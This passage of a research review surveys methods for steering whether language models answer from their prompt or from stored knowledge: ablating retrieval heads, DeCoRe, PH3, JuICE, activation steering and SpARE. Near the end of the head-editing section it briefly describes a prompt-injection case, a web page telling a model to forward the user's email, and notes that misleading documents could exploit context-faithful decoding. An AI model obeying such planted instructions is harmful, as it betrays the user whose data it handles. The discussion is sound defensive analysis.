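The Qwen2.5 result could mean that other parts of the model can take over lookup, or that the list of 58 heads was incomplete. The second seems more likely. To save computation, Bayram used a simplified score based only on where a head attends most strongly at the position where the answer begins. A stricter score, which tracks the head through the whole answer, picks out quite different heads. In Qwen2.5, only 22% of the heads that appeared on at least one list appeared on both.

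Another of Bayram's experiments shows that intervening on too few heads can hide a large effect. These models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers inside each head at different speeds, and the slowest rotations carry information about long distances. Bayram zeroed the slowest-rotating eighth of each chosen head. In Mistral-7B, this lowered accuracy by 0.005 when applied to 31% of the detected retrieval heads and by 0.69 when applied to all of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, applying it to half of the heads chosen by the stricter score lowered accuracy from 1.00 to zero. But Bayram did not repeat the whole-head knockout with the stricter list, so backup heads remain possible.

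Oddly, accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B was lower after zeroing an eighth of each of 30 heads (0.31) than after removing 58 heads completely (0.58). The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of texts, but a partly zeroed head may do more harm than a missing one if it keeps passing misleading information to later layers.

This partial edit can also be fairly selective. In OLMo-2, it lowered accuracy by 11.5% but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.9% on ordinary passages. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, perplexity rose by 10%.

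### Retrieval heads change from token to token

A retrieval score is an average, so a head with a high score may be inactive at a given token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, therefore recorded which heads were copying at each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active at a typical token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once. Consecutive tokens often used different heads.

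To test whether these momentary sets matter, they generated every token twice:

1. Run the model normally and note which heads are copying from the hidden sentence.
2. Discard the token.
3. Switch off those heads and generate the token again.

Switching off the active heads left the model unable to repeat a long random code at almost every text length and position. Switching off the same number of heads from a fixed list, or at random, caused failures in only some cases. When Lin and colleagues switched off just a few of the active heads, several heads from the fixed top 20 began copying in their place. Accuracy still fell, reaching zero with 20 heads off. They found a similar pattern on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. For that test, they scored heads by the share of attention on the relevant sentences.

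The comparison favours the momentary sets because Lin and colleagues chose them after seeing which heads were about to supply the right token. A fixed list has to be chosen without that information, and theirs also had only about 13 heads.

Their own figures suggest that longer fixed lists would include most of the active heads, although they argue the opposite. They measured the overlap between the list and the active heads by Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For Llama-3.1-8B, this fell from 0.35 with a list of 20 heads to 0.12 with a list of 100. But if only 13 heads are active, a list of 100 that contains them all has a similarity of just 0.13. The measured value, 0.1236, implies that the list contained at least 12.4 of the 13 on average. By the same calculation, the lists contained at least 89% of the active heads in each of the five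 models they tested.

A fixed list can include the heads responsible for nearly all word-for-word copying if it is long enough. But at any given token, most of the heads switched off were not copying anything, and some may have been doing other work.

### What a longer list costs

*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss in accuracy from zeroing between 10 and 100 heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in order of retrieval score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the figures for random heads are averages over several sets.

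| Task | Intact | Top 10 off | Random 10 off | Top 100 off | Random 100 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 69.7 | 64.3 | 69.5 | 56.6 | 66.5 |
| Questions about a document with an altered answer | 60.6 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 39.0 | 54.7 |
| Multi-step questions about documents, with reasoning | 69.8 | 59.9 | 69.7 | 23.3 | 44.8 |
| Following checkable instructions | 70.2 | 62.7 | 68.6 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
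| Trivia from memory | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 52.6 | 47.0 |

The second row is the cleanest test of lookup. Gema and colleagues replaced the true answer in each document with another name and counted that name as correct, so the model could get little help from memory. Switching off the first ten heads caused most of the drop in accuracy. Yet with 100 heads off, the model still gave the document's answer 39% of the time. With the same 100 heads off, it scored 56.6% on unaltered documents and 26% without a document.

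In this model, heads ranked below about 50th score less than 0.1, so the list of 100 included every head that meets Wu and colleagues' threshold. The remaining answers must have depended on some other mechanism. They may have come from heads that contribute to an answer without attending to the exact word the model is about to produce, which a copying score would miss. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) looks for such heads by measuring their contribution to the logits.

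Switching off retrieval heads causes large losses on other tasks. The instruction task includes requirements such as a minimum word count, which come from the user and which a developer would want the model to obey. The model scored 55.1% with 50 retrieval heads off and 66.2% with 50 random heads off, so the damage at that point isn't just a general effect of losing heads. With 100 heads off, the two scores were nearly equal.

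### Using the damaged model as a bad example

Gema and colleagues wanted to strengthen lookup, and found a use for the damaged model. Their method, DeCoRe, runs the intact model and a copy with its retrieval heads zeroed, then favours tokens that the intact model finds more likely than the copy does:

$$p(x) \propto \exp\big[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{intact}}(x) - \alpha \log p_{\text{zeroed}}(x)\big].$$

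Suppose the intact model gives the document's answer a probability of 0.5 and a remembered answer 0.4, while the damaged copy gives them 0.1 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 1$, the odds of the document's answer over the remembered one rise from 1.25 to about 11. In the main version, $\alpha$ is the entropy of the intact model's prediction, so the correction is strongest when the model is least certain.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DeCoRe raised accuracy on the altered documents from 60.6% to 66.1%, and on multi-step questions with reasoning from 69.8% to 74.5%. On unaltered documents the gain was only one point. The document questions used 10 zeroed heads, the number that worked best on that task. Summaries worked best with 90, which raised a factual consistency score from 47.6 to 66.1. With 10 heads the summary score was 57.5. Instruction following got slightly worse in this model but improved slightly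 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

Context-aware decoding, a simpler method, did better than DeCoRe on the altered documents. Like DeCoRe, it compares two sets of predictions, in this case with and without the document, but it needs no knowledge of heads. It reached 74.2% in the smaller model and 84.7% in the larger one, where DeCoRe reached 79.8%. However, *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (2025) points out that context-aware decoding needs the document supplied separately from the rest of the prompt, which DeCoRe does not. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, have since used a contrast similar to DeCoRe's as a training signal.

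A model that performs better on altered documents is repeating their false statements more faithfully. That is the right behaviour if the user trusts the document, but Gema and colleagues warn that someone could exploit it by supplying a misleading one. The formula could in principle also weaken lookup by an adjustable amount, since a negative $\alpha$ moves the output towards that of the damaged copy.

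### Is removing lookup a usable limit?

Removing retrieval heads is not worthwhile for most purposes. If nothing in a document should influence the answer, leaving the document out of the prompt is easier and more reliable than removing 100 heads, and it does not damage the model. Removing heads could be worthwhile only when the text has to stay in the prompt, but it would then block the facts the user wants along with everything else. It is also a poor way to remove distractions, because the intrusion heads that Kukreja and colleagues identified are largely separate from retrieval heads.

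When Wu and colleagues' edited models couldn't find the sentence, they generated a plausible but made-up answer instead of indicating the failure. A user could easily mistake that answer for something in the document.

A more promising approach is to leave the retrieval heads on and use them to decide which passages the model can read. Lin and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA. They hid the supplied text until a separate test suggested that the model was about to make something up. They then showed it only the passages that five retrieval heads attended to most. To choose the heads, they trained a small network to predict from the model's internal state which ones would be active.

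With this method, Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the right answer to 45.6% of questions, compared with 39.8% when the five heads came from a fixed list and 25.2% with no supplied text. The fixed list worked better in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, with 42.8% against 38.4%. The comparison did not include a model that could read all the text, so it is unclear how much the restriction lowered accuracy. The method keeps whatever the heads attend to, so it would hide a planted instruction only if those heads did not attend to it.

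## Can head edits decide whether a model trusts its prompt or its own knowledge?

Head edits can usually decide this for short factual questions, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Scaling a single attention head can make a model repeat a false answer from its prompt, and zeroing a few dozen heads can make it give the answer stored in its weights instead. But heads chosen using one kind of prompt can be the wrong ones for another, because the same head may make the stored answer more likely with one prompt and less likely with another. The most reliable method so far runs the model twice to avoid this problem.

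### Reversing a single head

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) uses prompts that contradict a model's knowledge, such as "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" The model can answer "London" from the prompt or "Warsaw" from memory. The paper pairs 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make about 63,000 of these prompts.

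Without editing, models answered from memory more often when the country's name was common in the training data. They were also less likely to repeat a false capital if that city's name was common. Larger models relied more on memory, up to the largest size tested, 2.8 billion parameters.

Yu and colleagues used 200 prompts to find heads whose direct contribution to the logits consistently favoured one of the two answers. They then tried multiplying each of these heads' outputs by different numbers. In Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, the strongest edit multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7. This goes further than zero ablation, because if the head used to add 1.0 to the logit of "Warsaw", it now subtracts 0.7. Across all the prompts, the edit raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86% (the paper's abstract gives 88%) and lowered the share taken from memory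 from 43% to 4%.

Head edits were less effective at making the model answer from memory. Amplifying the memory head or reversing a context head raised the share of answers from memory by only six or seven percentage points, to about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that editing attention heads may not be enough because feed-forward blocks store much of the model's knowledge. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found the same asymmetry when they added a steering vector instead of editing heads.

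The 86% figure also partly reflects a change in how the model phrased its answers. Before the edit, about 8,000 answers began with "The capital of [country] is". Afterwards, about 57,000 did, and 92% of answers with that opening gave the city from the prompt. The edited model seems to have been copying the whole sentence from the prompt, including the false capital. The unedited model often just repeated the country's name instead of giving either city.

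The edit didn't work on other subjects. Yu and colleagues applied it unchanged to varied facts, with prompts such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google". The model gave fewer answers from both the prompt and memory, and more invalid ones. When they translated the memory head's weights into words, many were place names. They concluded that the head handles geography, not a general preference for true statements.

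### Zeroing several dozen heads

Jin and colleagues' method, PH3, edits far more heads. Before designing it, they traced where GPT-2 XL gets each answer by masking attention from the last position to one part of the prompt at a time. They looked at cases in which the model answered correctly despite a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome". In the middle to late layers, masking the false capital made the correct one more likely, but masking the country's name in the same sentence made it less likely. Masking the whole sentence would therefore remove both the interference from "Rome" and the help that "France" gives the model in recalling Paris.

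PH3 then chooses and removes heads as follows:

1. Score every head for its support of the prompt's answer with the placeholder test for context heads.
2. Score every head for its support of the stored answer in the same way, but with the placeholder replacing the country's name in both the statement and the question.
3. To strengthen one of the answers, zero the heads with the most negative scores for it, meaning those that work against it.

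Jin and colleagues chose the share of heads to remove, between 1% and 15%, by trying several values on 200 examples. Removing 5% of heads, or about 60 in GPT-2 XL, usually worked well for short conflicts.

They tested PH3 on eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, using only capitals that each model could recall correctly. On average, the memory edit raised the share of answers drawn from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and the context edit raised the share drawn from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Head edits can therefore restore a stored answer, and the weak result in Pythia-1.4b probably came from editing only one head. Missing knowledge could explain only a small part of that result. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found in *Memory vs. Context?* that models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall at least 85% of capitals when the prompt contained no false statement.

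A written instruction was much less dependable in these older models. When GPT-2 XL was instructed to answer from memory and ignore the context, the share of its answers that came from memory fell from 59% to 12.5%. GPT-2 XL was not trained to follow instructions, so a current chat model would probably do better.

The heads that PH3 found using questions about capitals were also useful for other relations, though less so. In GPT-2 XL, the edit for memory raised answers from memory from 42% to 74% on questions about official languages, but only from 42% to 53% on questions about continents. Suppressing one answer doesn't guarantee that the model will give the other. On the continent questions, the edit for context reduced OPT-1.3B's answers from memory from 19% to 2%, but its answers from the prompt also fell, from 81% to 44%. More than half of its answers then matched neither source. Adding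 an instruction to use the context raised answers from the prompt to 92%.

Gains were smaller on a more realistic task, in which three models answered general questions with five retrieved passages in the prompt. Removing 3% of heads raised the share of correct answers by 4.8 points on average, while removing 5% raised it by only 2.6. Jin and colleagues report a gain of 6.2 points, but that figure also includes the effect of an instruction. They did not measure how the edit affects a model's other abilities, and they warn that the heads may have other functions.

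### When a head's role reverses

Jin and colleagues suggested that memory heads and context heads have mutually exclusive roles when the prompt conflicts with the model's own knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) more cautiously describes these roles as dominant rather than exclusive, and a test with longer prompts supports this view.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, prepared three versions of each question. The first had no false statement. The second, the simple conflict, had one false sentence, such as "LeBron James plays the sport of tennis". The third, the coherent conflict, followed that sentence with a fluent paragraph, in this example about James's fame and skill as a tennis player.

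They zeroed heads one at a time in Gemma-2b and measured how each answer's probability changed on questions about capitals. The table shows the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the prompt's answer in simple conflicts.

| Head removed | Prompt's answer, simple conflict | Stored answer, simple conflict | Prompt's answer, coherent conflict | Stored answer, coherent conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
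| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Li and colleagues call these "context heads", although Jin and colleagues would class a head as a memory head if removing it made the prompt's answer more likely. Half of these heads reversed their role. Removing head 3 in layer 9 to make the model follow its prompt would have the opposite effect whenever the prompt contained a persuasive paragraph.

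Some of this reversal may come from measuring probabilities instead of logits. When a model is almost certain of an answer, nearly any damage will make that answer less likely and others more likely. When Li and colleagues zeroed whole layers, almost every removal lowered the stored answer's probability if there was no conflict and raised it in coherent conflicts. General damage can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing either of the first two heads in the table still helped the prompt's answer in coherent conflicts.

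Zeroing more heads together did not always help more. In coherent conflicts, the stored answer had an average probability of 0.03. Zeroing the single best head raised it to 0.12, and zeroing the best three raised it to 0.24. Zeroing the best ten raised it to only 0.14, although Li and colleagues had chosen each of the ten because removing it alone helped. Their explanation is that removing a head changes the input to later heads, so a later head that was harmful in the intact model may become useful once earlier heads are removed.

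### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", to deal with both problems. It works as follows when the aim is to favour stored answers:

1. Take four example questions, each with no conflict, a simple conflict and a coherent conflict.
2. Amplify and suppress every head in turn, by several different amounts, and record how the probability of the stored answer changes.
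3. Discard any head whose edit does harm overall in any of the three versions. From the rest, keep the five best heads to amplify and the five best to suppress, or ten of each in larger models.
4. Run the model on a new prompt without edits and save the output of the chosen heads.
5. Run it on the same prompt again. To each chosen head's new output, add a positive multiple of its saved output to amplify it or a negative multiple to suppress it.

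The multiples come from tests on a separate set of questions. Ordinary scaling multiplies a head's output after earlier layers have been edited. JuICE instead adds or subtracts the output the head produced in the unedited model, which is the model used to test heads for selection.

Li and colleagues compared methods on six kinds of fact, including who wrote a book and where a company has its headquarters. JuICE used heads chosen only with questions about capitals. The table gives Gemma-2b's average accuracy in percent, where the true answer counts as correct.

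| Method | No conflict | Simple conflict | Coherent conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| JuICE's head selection, one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

PH3 helped in both kinds of conflict but lowered accuracy by 17 points when there was no conflict. In those no-conflict cases, accuracy on book authors fell from 73.0% to 33.3%. JuICE almost entirely avoided this loss of accuracy.

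With one run, JuICE beats PH3 by 18 points in simple conflicts and 10 in coherent ones, because it uses different heads and adjustable scaling. The second run adds another 16 and 21 points. PH3 also needed more data to choose its heads. Its results in the table are based on 200 examples, and with only four, its accuracy in coherent conflicts fell to 0.1%.

JuICE did even better in Llama-3-8B, with 84% to 85% accuracy in all three conditions. When Li and colleagues varied the prompts' wording, accuracy stayed at 84% without a conflict but fell to about 71% in both kinds of conflict, still far above the unedited model's 2%.

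JuICE was not always the best method. On simple conflicts, PH3 was slightly ahead in OLMo-7B (78.4% against 77.5%) and almost level in Llama-2-7B. In Phi-2, JuICE gave the right headquarters in only 2.1% of coherent conflicts, compared with 7.1% for the single-run version.

Like removing retrieval heads, this setting is useful only when the passage must stay in the prompt, for example because the user wants it translated while the model answers factual questions from memory. Li and colleagues did not test such a task.

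### Making the model follow the prompt

The opposite setting is more clearly useful because a retrieved document may be more recent than the model's training data. Li and colleagues tested it with five tasks. Four required unusual completions or answers that well-known text makes difficult, as in the prompt "Write a quote that ends in the word 'early': Better late than". In the fifth, NQ-Swap, the model had to answer questions about passages in which another name replaced the true answer.

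JuICE had the highest average accuracy in all six models. In Gemma-2b it raised the average from 45.0% to 66.2%, while PH3 reached 60.0% and context-aware decoding, which compares predictions with and without the document, reached 51.1%. But Li and colleagues had used proverb endings to choose the heads, and proverb endings were also one of the five tasks. JuICE's gain on that task was unusually large, and without that task its lead over PH3 in Gemma-2b falls from 6.2 points to 3.5.

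Of the five, NQ-Swap is the most similar to answering questions from retrieved documents, and its results depended heavily on the model. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the altered passage.

| Model | Unedited | Context-aware decoding | PH3 | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 38.7 | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24.5 | 29.8 | 48.2 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.5 | 34.7 | 25.3 | 35.3 |
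| OLMo-7B | 17.1 | 41.0 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| Phi-2 | 24.8 | 41.1 | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 10.4 | 37.0 | 11.5 | 13.0 |

Context-aware decoding beat JuICE by 11 to 24 points in the last three models and was within two points of it in Gemma-2b and Llama-3-8B. JuICE's head edits had a large advantage only in Llama-2-7B. For someone who can supply the document separately from the question, context-aware decoding is probably the better method to try first.

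### How one head can serve both sources

Li and colleagues also studied a transformer small enough to analyse by hand, with two layers, one attention head in each and no feed-forward blocks. In the recall task, the sequence contains a subject, such as France, and the model must give a stored answer, such as Paris. In the induction task, the model must repeat the token that followed an earlier copy of the final word, as an induction head does. The two tasks conflict when one sequence meets the conditions for both.

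The head in the first layer marks each position with the identity of the previous token. At the end of the sequence, the head in the second layer can then look for two things at once. It gives an attention score of $C_1$ to the token that followed the earlier copy of the final word, and a score of $C_2$ to the subject. All other positions score about zero. What the head writes also depends on what it reads. It copies an ordinary token with strength $C_3$, but converts a subject into its stored answer with strength $C_4$. After softmax, in a sequence of $T$ tokens, the logits are

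$$\text{prompt's answer} = \frac{e^{C_1} C_3}{Z}, \qquad \text{stored answer} = \frac{e^{C_2} C_4}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{C_1} + e^{C_2} + T - 2.$$

The denominator is the same for both, so the model gives the stored answer if $e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$ and the prompt's answer otherwise.

Suppose $T = 12$, $C_1 = 4$, $C_2 = 2$, $C_3 = 1$ and $C_4 = 2$. The prompt side is $e^4 \times 1 \approx 54.6$ and the memory side is $e^2 \times 2 \approx 14.8$, so the model follows the prompt. Raising $C_2$ to 3.5 increases the memory side to about 66.2, and the model switches to the stored answer. Attention scores have a large influence because they are exponents. Adding 0.7 to one has about the same effect on the comparison as doubling the corresponding writing strength. Li and colleagues expect writing strengths to depend partly on how many training examples the model saw, which would fit the effect of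 word frequency that Yu and colleagues found.

One head can perform both functions because they use different parts of its weights. The vectors for subjects and for ordinary tokens point in nearly unrelated directions, so the rule for one barely affects the rule for the other. Li and colleagues proved that ordinary training can produce such a head, although the proof uses a simplified form of attention and assumes that the first layer has already learned its task.

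The same small model shows how a head can reverse its role. With the first set of numbers, the logits are as follows.

| Edit | Prompt's answer | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| First layer's head zeroed | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Both heads zeroed | 0 | 0 |
| Both heads suppressed by JuICE | −0.70 | 0.60 |

In the intact model, both heads appear to support the prompt's answer. When the first is zeroed, the second no longer locates the token to copy. Its attention shifts to the subject, and it mainly supports the stored answer. Zeroing the second head too removes that support, leaving neither answer clearly favored. JuICE instead subtracts the second head's saved output from its new output, which gives 0.80 − 0.21 ≈ 0.60 for the stored answer and 0.05 − 0.76 ≈ −0.70 for the prompt's answer.

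This is a good argument for the second run, but Li and colleagues' proof compares JuICE only with zeroing both heads. Zeroing the first head alone would also give the stored answer, though by a smaller margin. The model also has only one head in each layer, so the two functions have to share it. A model with a thousand heads could in principle use separate heads for them.

### Evidence for shared heads in real models

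There is some evidence that attention heads in real models store facts as the small model assumes. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head in GPT-2 small whose weights map some country names to their capitals.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) tested more directly whether shared heads interfere with an edit. They studied conflicts between two facts stored in the same model, not between a prompt and memory. They further trained four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of invented people. Half of these people had two contradictory biographies, for example with different universities. The researchers then tried to switch the model's answer from one university to the other.

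Zeroing the 30 heads that contributed most to the unwanted answer succeeded in 43% to 65% of cases. Pham and colleagues then excluded every head that also contributed strongly to the wanted answer and zeroed only the rest, an average of 7 to 14 heads. Success rose to between 82% and 99% in three of the models but barely changed in GPT-2 XL. Removing fewer heads worked better because the original 30 included heads that supported both answers.

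Conflicts between real facts were harder to control. Fewer heads supported only one answer, and zeroing those heads switched 20% to 51% of answers. An edit based on JuICE amplified 30 heads that supported the wanted answer. It switched 84% to 99% of answers about invented people and 48% to 78% of answers about real facts.

These results are more favourable than an operator could expect in practice, because Pham and colleagues chose the heads separately for each question, which required knowing both possible answers. They also tested a fixed set of heads, those that ranked highly in at least half of the conflicts, by replacing their outputs with outputs from a model trained without the contradictions. This switched 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of answers about real facts, which suggests that no single set of heads determines the answer in all such conflicts.

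### What short factual questions leave untested

A question's phrasing can affect whether a model answers from its prompt or its memory as much as any of these edits can. Fouilhé and colleagues ran Yu and colleagues' prompts on 31 models without editing any heads. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points.

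Irrelevant text also changed the share of false answers. In Pythia-2.8B, putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised it from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, the same text reduced it by as much as 28 or 39 points. A scaling factor tuned on one template could therefore be far too strong or too weak for another. Li and colleagues' tests with reworded prompts only partly address this, because the new wordings were still short templates about the same facts.

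Each test also treats one source as correct throughout. A real document might give the right name for a new chief executive but the wrong year for the company's founding. An edit that favours the document would get the year wrong, and one that favours memory would probably get the name wrong. Neither PH3 nor JuICE includes a way to determine which source is right for a particular fact. Li and colleagues say they did not study documents that are only partly irrelevant, or questions where the two answers are hard to separate.

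Most answers are a word or a short phrase, so the tests barely measure whether an edited model can still reason through a problem or write a coherent page. This gap is serious because zeroing retrieval heads damaged multi-step reasoning much more than simple recall.

Yu et al. and Jin et al. both suggest that such edits could protect against prompt injection. Their experiments support this only where an attacker plants a false claim that contradicts what the model learned in training. If a web page tells a model to forward the user's email, the model has no stored answer for the edit to strengthen, so a model edited to always name capitals from its training might still follow the instruction.

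## Can one direction in a model's activations set how much it relies on context?

A single direction can set how much a model relies on context when it answers short factual questions, at least in the models tested so far, most of which have 1 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing one number inside the model can switch its answer between a false statement in the prompt and the fact stored in its weights. That number carries no information about which source is right. There is very little evidence on answers longer than a few words.

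### Adding a vector and setting a coordinate

The simplest version of activation steering adds a fixed vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

To find $v$, researchers often run the model on two groups of prompts that differ in one respect, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other.

Another version sets a value instead of adding one. If $u$ is a vector of length 1, then $u \cdot h$ measures how far the activation $h$ extends along $u$. The following edit gives that coordinate a chosen value $c$ and leaves the rest of $h$ alone:

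$$h' = h + (c - u \cdot h)\,u.$$

Suppose the coordinate is 2 in one prompt and −5 in another, and the operator wants −6. Setting the coordinate to −6 moves the first activation by 8 and the second by 1. Adding $-8u$ to both would produce coordinates of −6 and −13, and −13 might be well outside the range that later layers normally receive.

### Finding the direction with pairs of prompts

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses the second version. Each prompt contains a false statement, an instruction and a question, such as "The capital of France is London", "Ignore the context" and "What is the capital of France?" A matching prompt changes only the instruction, to "Only listen to the context". The right answer is Paris under the first instruction and London under the second, and any difference between the model's internal states on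 the two prompts must come from the instruction.

They measured pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right. A model that always repeats the prompt's answer gets half of the individual answers right but has a pair accuracy of zero.

The main dataset covers 23 kinds of fact and places each false statement in a paragraph of supporting text. After fine-tuning on this task, the instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 reached pair accuracies of 85% to 95%. Llama reached about 88% without any fine-tuning when the prompt included ten worked examples.

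Minder and colleagues then searched the fine-tuned Llama model for the place where the instruction takes effect:

1. Run both prompts in a pair. At the last token, copy the combined output of the attention heads in each layer from one run into the other, adding layers until the other run's answer appears.
2. Drop the earliest layers for as long as the switch still works. This left layers 12 to 16.
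3. Freeze the model and train a direction $u$ in the residual stream after layer 16. Replace one prompt's coordinate along $u$ with the other's, and adjust $u$ to make the answer switch.
4. Delete the instruction from the prompt. Set the coordinate to 6 for the prompt's answer or −6 for the stored answer.

Layers 12 to 16 seem to encode which source the model uses, not the answer. When Minder and colleagues steered the model towards its prompt, the false answer stayed unlikely until after layer 24. The direction therefore summarises the output of many attention heads, but the search does not identify which heads matter.

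### Using the same direction in other models

In the fine-tuned model, setting the coordinate gave a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for the written instruction. The same direction gave 73% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the fine-tuning, far better than written instructions did in that model. Minder and colleagues report only the combined score, so steering toward the context and steering away from it must each have worked at least 73% of the time, but nearly all of the failures could have been in one of the two.

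In the base version of Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions, pair accuracy was zero. But with ten worked examples in the prompt, steering worked better on the base model than on the fine-tuned one. The direction apparently helps only if the model can already do the task in some form.

They also tried two new datasets, one that requires an extra step of reasoning and one that redefines part of a sum. In the second, the prompt might state that 5 = 9 and then ask for (5 + 1) / 2, so the stored answer is 3 and the prompt's answer is 5. Steering matched or beat written instructions on both datasets, but instructions were easy to match on arithmetic, where even the fine-tuned model did much worse with them. Models were generally better at giving the prompt's answer when they could copy it than when they had to work it out.

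Minder and colleagues think the direction is fundamental to whether these models rely on context. Their best evidence is that models which followed the written instructions better also had a larger gap between the two instructions along this direction (correlation 0.908). They found similar directions in Mistral and Gemma, but the settings needed were ±5 in Mistral and −100 and 150 in Gemma.

*Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) interprets a similar result more cautiously. It applies the method to conflicts between an image and stored knowledge, and raises average pair accuracy in six models from 14.7% to 37.7%. A random vector does not produce this improvement. Because training produced the direction, the paper concludes only that a controllable direction is reachable, not that the original model already used it. A single direction also forces a choice between sources. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction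 Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) uses two dimensions, one for each source, so that a model can draw on both.

### A vector from relevant and irrelevant sentences

Farahani and colleagues found a steering vector without fine-tuning a model. They placed the same false answer in two kinds of sentence, one relevant to the question and one irrelevant. When the question asked which continent Elkhorn Ridge is in, the relevant sentence put the ridge in the Americas, while the irrelevant one mentioned the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. They averaged the model's activations at the false answer's tokens separately for each kind of sentence, using several thousand examples that covered 27 kinds of fact. They then subtracted the relevant average from the irrelevant one and called the result an arbitration vector.

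Adding this vector should make a relevant statement look irrelevant to later layers. When Gemma2-2B read a false but relevant statement, it almost never gave the stored answer. After 30 times the vector was added at the best layer, it gave the stored answer 66% of the time on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The figure was only 25% for the smaller OLMo-2-1B. Attention to the false answer fell in later layers and attention to the subject of the question rose, so the vector seems to work partly by redirecting attention heads.

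To induce copying instead, Farahani and colleagues subtracted three times the vector when the prompt mentioned a name without connecting it to the question. Gemma2-2B then gave that name as its answer in 34% of cases, and OLMo-2-1B in 15%. They say that copying is easier to induce than recall because it needs weaker steering, does little damage to fluency and works at several token positions. But copying succeeded less often than recall in these tests. The comparison is also uneven, because the copying test required the model to answer with an irrelevant name, which hardly any user would want.

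Steering restored the stored answer only when it was applied to the tokens of the false answer. Steering at the last token was too late. An operator would therefore have to know which words in a document are false before using the vector, which makes it more useful for studying models than for protecting them from unknown documents. Scaling the vector by 100 caused the quality of the text to collapse in both directions.

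### Editing a small set of features

In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), Zhao, Devoto and colleagues suspected that ordinary steering vectors change too many things at once. Their method, SpARE, uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

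SpARE uses activations from questions with a false passage, grouped by whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. It selects the features most informative about this choice. To favour memory, it reduces the features linked to the passage and increases those linked to memory, by amounts that depend on the current activation. For example, if a passage feature has a value of 5 and averages 3 when the model follows passages, SpARE subtracts 3. If a memory feature has a value of 1 and averages 4 when the model answers from memory, SpARE adds 3.

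The table gives the percentage of exact matches on NQ-Swap's altered passages. "Chosen examples" means worked examples in the prompt that demonstrate the desired source.

| Method | Stored answer, Llama-3-8B | Stored answer, Gemma-2-9B | Passage's answer, Llama-3-8B | Passage's answer, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 26.6 | 26.3 | 42.7 | 46.0 |
| Adding a steering vector (ActAdd) | 37.9 | 27.7 | 51.9 | 46.9 |
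| Context-aware decoding | 33.7 | 41.2 | 65.7 | 63.1 |
| Chosen examples | 43.7 | 43.1 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 44.1 | 77.7 | 73.8 |

SpARE was the best method in every column, but choosing the right examples came within five points of it and needs no access to the model's activations. Examples were less dependable on a second dataset, Macnoise, where those meant to encourage use of the passage lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 69% to 52%, while SpARE raised it to 92%. These scores cannot be compared with JuICE's results on NQ-Swap, because Zhao and colleagues included three worked examples in every prompt, even for the unedited model.

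They also tested parts of the edit separately. When they removed features without adding any, the model could not give either answer. Adding features without removing any worked worse than making no edit. A fixed edit that did not depend on the current activation had almost no effect. Minder and colleagues' method also adjusts to the current activation, which may help explain its success, although they did not compare it with adding a fixed vector.

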